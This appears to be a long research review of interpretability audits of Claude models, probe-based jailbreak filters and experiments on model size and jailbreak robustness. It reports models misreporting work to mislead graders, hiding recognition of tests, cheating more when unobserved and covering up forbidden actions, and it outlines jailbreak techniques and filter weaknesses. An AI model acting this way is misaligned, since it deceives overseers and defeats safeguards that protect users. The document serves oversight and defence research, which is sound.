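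Editing an explanation gives some causal evidence. Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the references from rabbits to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house". However, only about half of the attempts worked, and some of the lines made little sense.

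### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model began to use it, and in one case before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The model seemed to focus heavily on inferring the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

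Automated behavioural tests had also shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its software tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct sum was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate internal technique, which traces how features contribute to an output, supported this account. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

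A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line saying it hadn't. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

In all three cases, the outputs contained the fault, and a careful reader of the Mythos script could have spotted the false declaration. Reading the activations added a likely cause or motive, which is useful to a developer fixing the problem, but it didn't reveal a failure that testing had missed.

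Anthropic also chose to publish these successes about its own models, without reporting how many leads produced nothing. No second team investigated the same faults without the tool. Someone who saw a model answer English questions in Russian might well have searched the training data anyway.

### Unspoken recognition of tests

The audit's most important finding was mostly not visible in the model's outputs. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

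To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. An automated grader flagged a transcript if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion that it was being tested. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts only on the blackmail test. For comparison, the grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

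The 5 percent line is not a very reliable cutoff. With 50 explanations per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Also, 2 flags in 50 sessions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. A single evaluation slightly above the line is therefore only weak evidence of awareness, although the difference across many evaluations is harder to dismiss.

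Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers also changed things that should affect its belief. They built a steering vector from prompts that told the model it was being tested. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all of them. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

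The steering result is partly circular. If researchers add information about testing to the activations, a tool that describes activations should mention testing. The result confirms that the tool can detect such information, but not that the information was present before steering. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because the researchers changed only the text.

The experiments didn't include a behavioural baseline. A language model that simply read the transcripts might also have judged the rewritten prompts less test-like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking Opus whether it was in an evaluation might work too. They prefer their tool because a question could prompt the model to draw new conclusions, and a deceptive model could lie in reply. Those are good reasons, but the experiments didn't compare the two methods.

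On the blackmail test, the tool detected less awareness than the model expressed in its own words, partly because the 50 sampled tokens covered so little of a long response. Even the explanations at tokens next to where the model stated its suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

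### An auditing benchmark

Only one test of the autoencoder has had both a known answer and a comparison group. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the planted problem from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits the biases of reward models. During training, the model read invented research, attributed to Oxford University, that described 52 such biases, and then learned to act on 47 of them. An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

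Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without any of the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools hadn't done reliably. Typically, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then found an explanation that linked the habit to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders showed features for single habits but not for the idea connecting them, and they didn't reliably raise the success rate.

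The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data, but it didn't help agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented research was easy to find. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents discovered, so it was again more useful for explaining behaviour than for finding it.

Two features of the set-up favoured the autoencoder. The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. They also chose a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. At a later layer, the explanations named individual biases but not the general idea. An auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to read.

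The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned the invented research. Some of what it wrote may have come from that learning rather than from the activation. Its output can still give an auditor a lead, but it does not prove what the model was doing at a particular moment.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test undermines the results only if it then behaves differently. Developers discuss such problems in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says that the model doesn't always say so when it recognises a test. Anthropic also reports that when the model took reckless actions for a user, its internals indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules.

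The figures are higher for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, which means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The share was 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

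The two-fifths figure is based on a judge's interpretation of internal readouts. It doesn't establish that awareness altered the model's behaviour in that share of the audit, because a model could think about being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. As cheema points out, the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it made the model behave better or worse, so a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

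The direct experiment is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see what it does. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes this as part of Anthropic's research programme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar steering experiments, in which subtracting the test vector reduced the model's measured awareness of being tested, but they did not measure whether the model then behaved worse.

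A simple prompting experiment gives a clearer answer for one case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs. Starting the prompt with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single environment, with a sentence chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

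Still, compared with the 43 percent figure, this is better evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does, and it required no access to activations. Its weakness is that it can be very hard to convince a model that it isn't being tested, although telling it that it is being tested is easy. Suppressing the signal would work on an unchanged prompt, so it could reveal something that prompts can't, but it would need a random control like the one Jiang and colleagues used.

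### Why developers want internal methods more

Developers have become more interested in these methods mainly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A text-only monitor will miss more if more of a model's reasoning happens in its activations.

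The other reason is a run of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and its own account may not be reliable. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing its causes. OpenAI's interest seems to have grown too. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the company discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

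There is a strong case that developers need more than text to evaluate models, but that need doesn't make the existing tools more accurate. Some are also too slow for routine monitoring. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so it is impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Tools that need less computation can cover more. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes an automated check that sampled transcripts during training and used sparse-autoencoder features to look for deception, among other things. Developers use even simpler tools to monitor traffic from millions of users.

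### Probes as jailbreak filters

A filter stops conversations that look dangerous, whether or not the model would have refused. Red-teaming a product therefore tests the model and the filter together. This matters for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has stronger safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone.

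Anthropic's researchers developed the probe described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to screen traffic with less compute. Their earlier filter used one text classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers got past it by scattering a request across a longer text or disguising the model's answer. Some of these attacks also made the answers worse, and two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent. A classifier that read the prompt and the answer together resisted attacks better but used 50 percent more compute.

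Their probe scores the conversation token by token as the model writes. The training labels, however, apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, and weight the training loss at each position t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

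where z(t) is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the conversation. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. A low score on a harmless opening then costs the probe almost nothing, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot.

The team compared this probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming conversations, setting each method to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe, which used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with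 the Haiku classifier's than the small classifier's did, so the probe probably shared fewer of the Haiku classifier's mistakes.

The comparison is good evidence that activations can add to what a text classifier detects, because it used the same conversations and the same refusal rate. But it covers detecting harmful conversations, not how well the model resists jailbreaks. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

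In the final system, a probe monitors everything Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes and sends suspicious conversations to a Haiku classifier. The combined score for these conversations is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month, and red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it. The table compares it with the text-only systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

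| Filter | Compute | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. A more efficient text classifier reduces compute by a factor of about three, and the probe accounts for most of the remaining reduction. The system would refuse one conversation in 2,000. Some of those conversations may have been harmful, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05 percent. That is far below the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its original system, but slightly above the rates for the two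 text-only systems in the middle of the table.

The gain in robustness is much less certain. If the new system were no better than the pair of text classifiers, and attempts succeeded independently, red-teamers would still have about a 48 percent chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as good as the oldest system, the chance would be about 12 percent. The systems are also hard to compare because they protected different Claude models, and the target questions and the red-teamers' rewards changed too. The counts also do not show what the most skilled attackers can do. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the pair of text classifiers, with much effort and automated tools.

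### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that the main difficulty was the length of prompts. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so one harmful request inside a huge body of code barely affects the result. A probe that takes the highest score of any token avoids this problem, but any one of a million tokens can then trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

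The compromise probe takes the highest weighted average over any run of ten tokens. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini models prompted to detect attacks from the text. The weighted error counts false alarms on everyday requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

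| Method | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% | 3.71% |
| Improved probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
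| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% | 6.18% |

The paper states in places that its best probes outperform the language models, but in its own results Flash and Pro have a slightly lower weighted error. Kramár and colleagues also call the performance "comparable", which is fairer and still remarkable for a method that needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The language models were only prompted for the task. Eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement, but training might. The error rates come from test sets, many of them artificial, and not from the performance of the probes that Google has since put into Gemini.

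No method was best at everything. The improved probe caught more of the known jailbreaks than any of the Gemini models did, but missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did. Such differences are one reason to combine a probe with a language model. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. When Flash classified the most uncertain 8 percent of cases, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

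The other reason is that this arrangement saves compute. The model has already calculated the activations, so running a probe on all traffic takes almost no extra compute, and the larger classifier has to read only what the probe sends it. A false alarm by the probe then usually wastes a little compute rather than denying someone an answer. Anthropic's probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, so if it had been the only filter at that threshold, it would have refused about one conversation in 18.

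Developers still have to decide how many harmless requests to refuse to stop attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false alarms. Probes have repeatable blind spots, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter. A low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how long a filter will keep stopping attacks, and developers still need red-teamers to test this.

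## Experiments on model size and jailbreak robustness

Most experiments on how jailbreaks work use small open models, so it matters whether larger models fail in the same ways and as often. "Scale" can mean more parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), more safety training, more reasoning before the model answers, or more computing power spent on each attack. All four tend to grow from one generation of models to the next, so comparing an old small model with a new large one can't show which of them caused any difference in robustness.

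Early comparisons suggested that model size alone has little effect on robustness. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found a weak correlation between size and resistance to red-teaming, but *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) points out that they had only three model sizes. In 2024, the HarmBench team tested model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family. The team argued that training data and procedure matter more, according to *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026).

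### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes. They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tests involved classifying text, because even tiny models can do this well and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. They fine-tuned the models for up to six tasks, such as detecting spam or checking whether two passwords match. An attack added a short string of tokens to a text the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model then misclassified the text.

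Larger models were sometimes more robust, but not reliably. On recognising positive film reviews, a gradient-based attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, however, the attack worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. On comparing word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on two of their four classification tasks.

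The seventh task was closer to a jailbreak test. The researchers attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful questions, counting only questions that the model had refused before the attack. This time, the attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training and larger models learn more from each training example.

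That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate safety training, because the chat models were also writing answers instead of choosing labels. The models were also tested on different questions, because each was attacked only on those it had refused beforehand, which was 56 percent for the smallest model and 98 percent for the largest. This difference probably didn't create the trend, since the smallest model was tested on the questions it refused most readily, which should have made it look more robust.

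Better evidence comes from *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacked examples with the correct labels. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but used more compute overall, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. They were also more robust to a slightly different attack, though no model was robust to a very different one.

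### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Attackers can respond to adversarial training by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2 percent success rate as the defender trains more. If A is the attacker's compute and D the defender's, a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes corresponds to

A = c × D^s

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. When the defender doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2^s. With a slope of 1, both sides have to double their spending. With an invented slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much. After ten doublings, the defender would be spending 1,024 times the original amount and the attacker only 32 times.

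The slope was below 1 for every Pythia model tested on spam, so if attacker and defender increase their compute at the same rate, attacks succeed more often. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a method that the training hadn't covered. But a slope below 1 doesn't mean that an attack takes less compute than the defence. The developer trains the model once, while the attackers in this experiment had to run a new search for every text.

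With the same amount of defensive training, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Part of the increase is because every step of an attack runs the target model, and larger models take more compute to run. The projection also extends a trend among spam classifiers to much larger models, so it is weak evidence about whether chat models will ever require too much compute to jailbreak.

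### Chat models of different sizes

Pal tested chat models over a wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published jailbreak wrappers. The last column of the table shows how much the wrappers multiplied the odds of a harmful answer. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of requests that got a harmful answer.

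| Model | Plain requests | Wrapped requests | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 times |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 times |

The wrappers raised the rate of harmful answers by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 11 for the largest, but much of that difference comes from the models' different rates on plain requests. Across all 12 models, the wrappers multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18. The large models' apparent advantage on this measure nearly disappears if the judge wrongly flags just 1 percent of harmless answers, because these models gave so few harmful answers to plain requests. Larger models therefore seem to refuse more reliably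 overall, but not to be much better at resisting wrappers. Ranking the 12 models by their harmful answers to plain requests gave almost the same order as ranking them by their answers to wrapped ones (a rank correlation of 0.96), so plain requests are a strong behavioural baseline for any internal method that rates whole models.

Pal acknowledges a flaw in the size comparison. The small models ran locally with weights compressed to 4 bits, while the large ones ran on commercial services with different settings. These differences can't explain the whole trend, because the two smaller Qwen models ran the same way and still differed by almost 20 points on wrapped requests. The judge was also less reliable on small models, whose answers were often incoherent. When Pal subtracted each model's share of incoherent answers from its success rate, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged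 about 40 percent, compared with about 16 percent for the large ones.

Differences between developers can affect robustness more than size does. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 25.4 percent of wrapped requests, while Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters (about 13 billion used for each token), did so for 41.0 percent.

### Larger models that are easier to jailbreak

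Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. They tested five DeepSeek models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The table shows how often plain requests and a gradient-based attack produced harmful answers.

| Parameters | Plain requests | Gradient-based attack |
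|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% |
| 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% |
| 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% |

The attack's success rate rose from 33 percent on the smallest model to 55 percent on the largest, but not steadily. The attack did much better than a direct request only at 32 billion parameters. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that increasing model size may worsen misalignment, but a result from one model is weak evidence for this.

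A model gives a harmful answer only if it is both willing and able to. Plain requests had a high success rate, so these models had evidently received little effective refusal training. Another possible explanation is therefore that the larger models gave harmful answers more often because they were better at following the attacker's instructions. In a well-trained family, greater size can also make refusals more reliable, and this can outweigh the improvement in following instructions.

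Some attacks depend on the target model's abilities. In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) tested an attack that exploits a model's ability to reason about opposites. They compared smaller and larger models from the same families, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the attack succeeded about 8 to 12 percentage points more often on the larger ones. They attribute this to the larger models' greater skill at following instructions.

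The same ability can also help the defender. When Sachdeva and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to work out the intent behind a request before answering, the attack's success rate on their three test sets fell from between 54 and 76 percent to 8 percent or less. The instruction might also make the model refuse more harmless requests, so a developer would need to measure those refusals as well as the attack's success. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that giving models more compute for reasoning at answer time reliably improves robustness. A change in a model's reasoning budget can therefore change how often attacks succeed, even if its parameter count stays the same.

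In other families, the most vulnerable model is mid-sized. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks separately for each open model they tested. Attack success peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. They warn against inferring that models become vulnerable at a particular size. They had generated their starting prompts with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, which may have contributed to the Qwen2.5 peak but wouldn't explain the other two.

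A study can also miss a real effect because it has too few models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12). They conclude that size doesn't predict robustness. But with seven models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the result is compatible with either a strong effect or none. The models also came from five developers, so the correlation mixes the effect of size with differences in training.

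Their results also depended heavily on the judge. A text-matching rule gave Llama-3.1-8B a success rate of 40.8 percent, while a language-model judge gave it 18.4 percent. Most of the gap arose because the rule looked for refusals with straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the model's 250 answers were refusals with curly ones.

### The compute needed for a jailbreak

Jailbreak success rates are usually measured over a fixed number of attempts, so a test that allows ten tries gives the same score to a model that produces a harmful answer immediately and one that does so only on the tenth try. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the work factor from computer security, which is the effort needed to break a system. Its *risk–compute curve* plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average compute used per request, including compute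 for the target model, the judge and any model that helps write the attack.

The table gives one point on the curve for each of three Qwen2.5 chat models: the compute used, in trillions of arithmetic operations, by the time the attack has broken half of the requests. It then gives the share of requests broken within ten steps.

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20, 99% | 174, 81% | 400, 73% |
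| Rewriting by another model | 16, 99% | 34, 97% | 39, 97% |
| Fixed templates | 8, 99% | 13, 98% | 23, 94% |

The gradient-based attack took 20 times as much compute to break the largest model as to break the smallest, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. The researchers conclude that size gives strong protection against the gradient-based attack and little against templates. An attacker would choose templates, so size barely protected these models in practice.

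Even the 20-fold increase overstates how much harder the model became to break. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each gradient step on it takes roughly 15 times as much compute. After adjusting for this, the attack took only about a third more effort. The drop in attack success within ten steps, from 99 to 73 percent, is better evidence that the larger model resisted the gradient attack. For an attacker who uses a commercial service, the price may also not rise in proportion to the compute used.

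Training affected robustness more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training. Jailbreak templates succeeded on every request before the model had learned to follow instructions, and on 50 percent after it was first fine-tuned on example answers. Their success rate then rose to 67 percent after training on people's preferences and 90 percent after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A developer who tested the model only after the first fine-tuning stage would have underestimated the final model's risk.

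Safety training had mixed effects. Within ten steps, the rewriting attack succeeded on 75 percent of requests to a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 98 percent for the original. At low budgets, however, the original was more robust. The gradient-based attack succeeded on 67 percent of requests to the safety-trained version, compared with 36 percent for the original. Which of two models is more robust can therefore depend on both the attack and the budget.

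### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to try again with a slightly altered prompt. *Escaping Alignment* models how success grows when an attacker does this. Each request has a barrier E, and an average attempt breaks it with probability e^(−E). After N attempts, the share of requests broken is approximately

1 − average of exp(−N × e^(−E))

where the average runs over all requests. The barriers roughly follow a bell curve, whose mean and spread differ between models.

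The spread in success rates across requests matters because attackers quickly break the easy requests and then need many more attempts for the hard ones. Suppose every request to model A has a 5 percent chance of giving a harmful answer on each try. For model B, half of the requests have a 20 percent chance and the other half 0.1 percent. On one try, B looks twice as vulnerable, at about 10 percent compared with 5. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has broken 99 percent of the requests to A but only 55 percent of those to B.

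The barriers fitted to real models show a similar reversal. With these barriers, the formula gives a success rate of about 17 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 6 percent for Gemma 2 9B after one attempt, but about 86 percent for Llama and 96 percent for Gemma after 100 attempts. Recording how many attempts it took to break each request would reveal this reversal, which can't be seen from a success rate measured at only one number of attempts.

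Earlier studies described the growth in success as a power law, which would let an evaluator extrapolate by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The new measurements show that the slope keeps changing, so a line fitted to 100 attempts becomes inaccurate well before 10,000. The barrier model predicted the share of unbroken requests at 10,000 attempts much more accurately. An evaluator might therefore be able to use a fairly small test to predict how often persistent attackers would succeed.

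The absolute numbers are much less trustworthy than the shape of the curves. In an audit of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, people agreed with the main judge on only 14 percent of the answers it flagged as harmful. The curves kept the same shape under a stricter judge. The study also found higher barriers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 3-billion one. This difference is weak evidence about size, because the study had adjusted the strength of the random alterations for each model to get similar success rates.

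### The gap between attacker and target

An attack can also improve because a better model designs it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first removed the attacking models' refusal training so that these models would take part. Each attacker had up to 25 tries per request with each of four methods, and the researchers recorded the best method's success rate.

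They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For an attacker with score a and a target with score t, the capability gap is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the median trend across most of the targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target both score 80 percent, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31 percent. The predicted rate falls to about 8 percent if the attacker scores 60 percent and the target scores 80 percent, and rises to 71 percent if those scores are reversed.

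An attack success rate therefore depends on both the target and the attacker, so it can become outdated. A deployed model that doesn't change will become easier to break when someone releases a more capable open model to attack it with. Panfilov and colleagues recommend repeating robustness tests whenever this happens.

Safety training can outweigh capability here as well. Four early Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, were far more robust than their capability scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the general trend. They suspect these models received unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the same trend as other model families.

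Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They treat a human as an attacker who scores 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro and never improves. Real red-teamers learn from each other and can use AI models, so the forecast is much less certain than the measured trend between models.

### How large the models in probe studies are

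The main tests of whether probes can predict jailbreak success, by Kirch and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used models with up to 12 billion to test predictions of harmful answers to prompts that contained no jailbreak. Probes for other tasks have been tested on larger models. Liu and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful prompts in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and teams in the *Aletheia's Quest* competition built lie detectors for models with up to 120 billion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run probes on commercial models whose sizes they don't publish.

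*Escaping Alignment* adds a test within that range. Its probe uses an altered prompt's activations to predict whether the prompt is more or less likely than average to get a harmful answer. On prompts held out from training, the probe explained 69 percent of the variation between versions of the same request. In all five models, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters, the probe worked best at a layer 80 to 95 percent of the way through the network. This suggests the probe could help find the most dangerous version of a known request, although the labels came from the same unreliable judge.

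There is some evidence that larger models represent harmful requests more distinctly. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' tests, internal scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones less well in Qwen3-1.7B than in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, which differed little from each other. Pal's probe separated refusal from compliance well on wrapped requests in Phi-3.5-mini but not in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two models come from different developers, so the difference may have little to do with size. But Li and colleagues' probes did no better on mixed-language prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in smaller ones, and Agarwal and colleagues' steering results showed no consistent effect of size.

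These experiments don't establish whether probes predict jailbreak success better or worse as models grow. To find out, researchers would need to train probes on several sizes of one model family, using the same attacks and labels, and compare each probe with a text-based score. That experiment becomes harder as models resist more attacks, because training a probe requires examples of successful ones. Pal's 400 wrapped requests produced about 283 harmful answers from the smallest Qwen model and about 50 from the largest.

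## Jailbreak robustness across successive frontier models

Tests of successive releases can show whether the models people use have become harder to jailbreak, but rarely why, because developers usually change the filters around a model at the same time as its size, training and reasoning.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023. Its red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work across a range of harmful requests and get answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they had tested.

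Some systems, though, had become much harder to jailbreak. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and over 7 hours to jailbreak the later one.

The two times aren't quite comparable, because the expert broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the later system. The Institute also doesn't name the systems or say whether the same developer made both, so part of the 40-fold increase could be a difference between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said that the latest models from some developers take his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others take about five hours.

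Davies calls the time experts take to find a jailbreak a rough metric, and it depends on the experts as well as the model. He says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. So even if the time to a jailbreak stayed the same from one release to the next, the model might have become more robust against any fixed attack.

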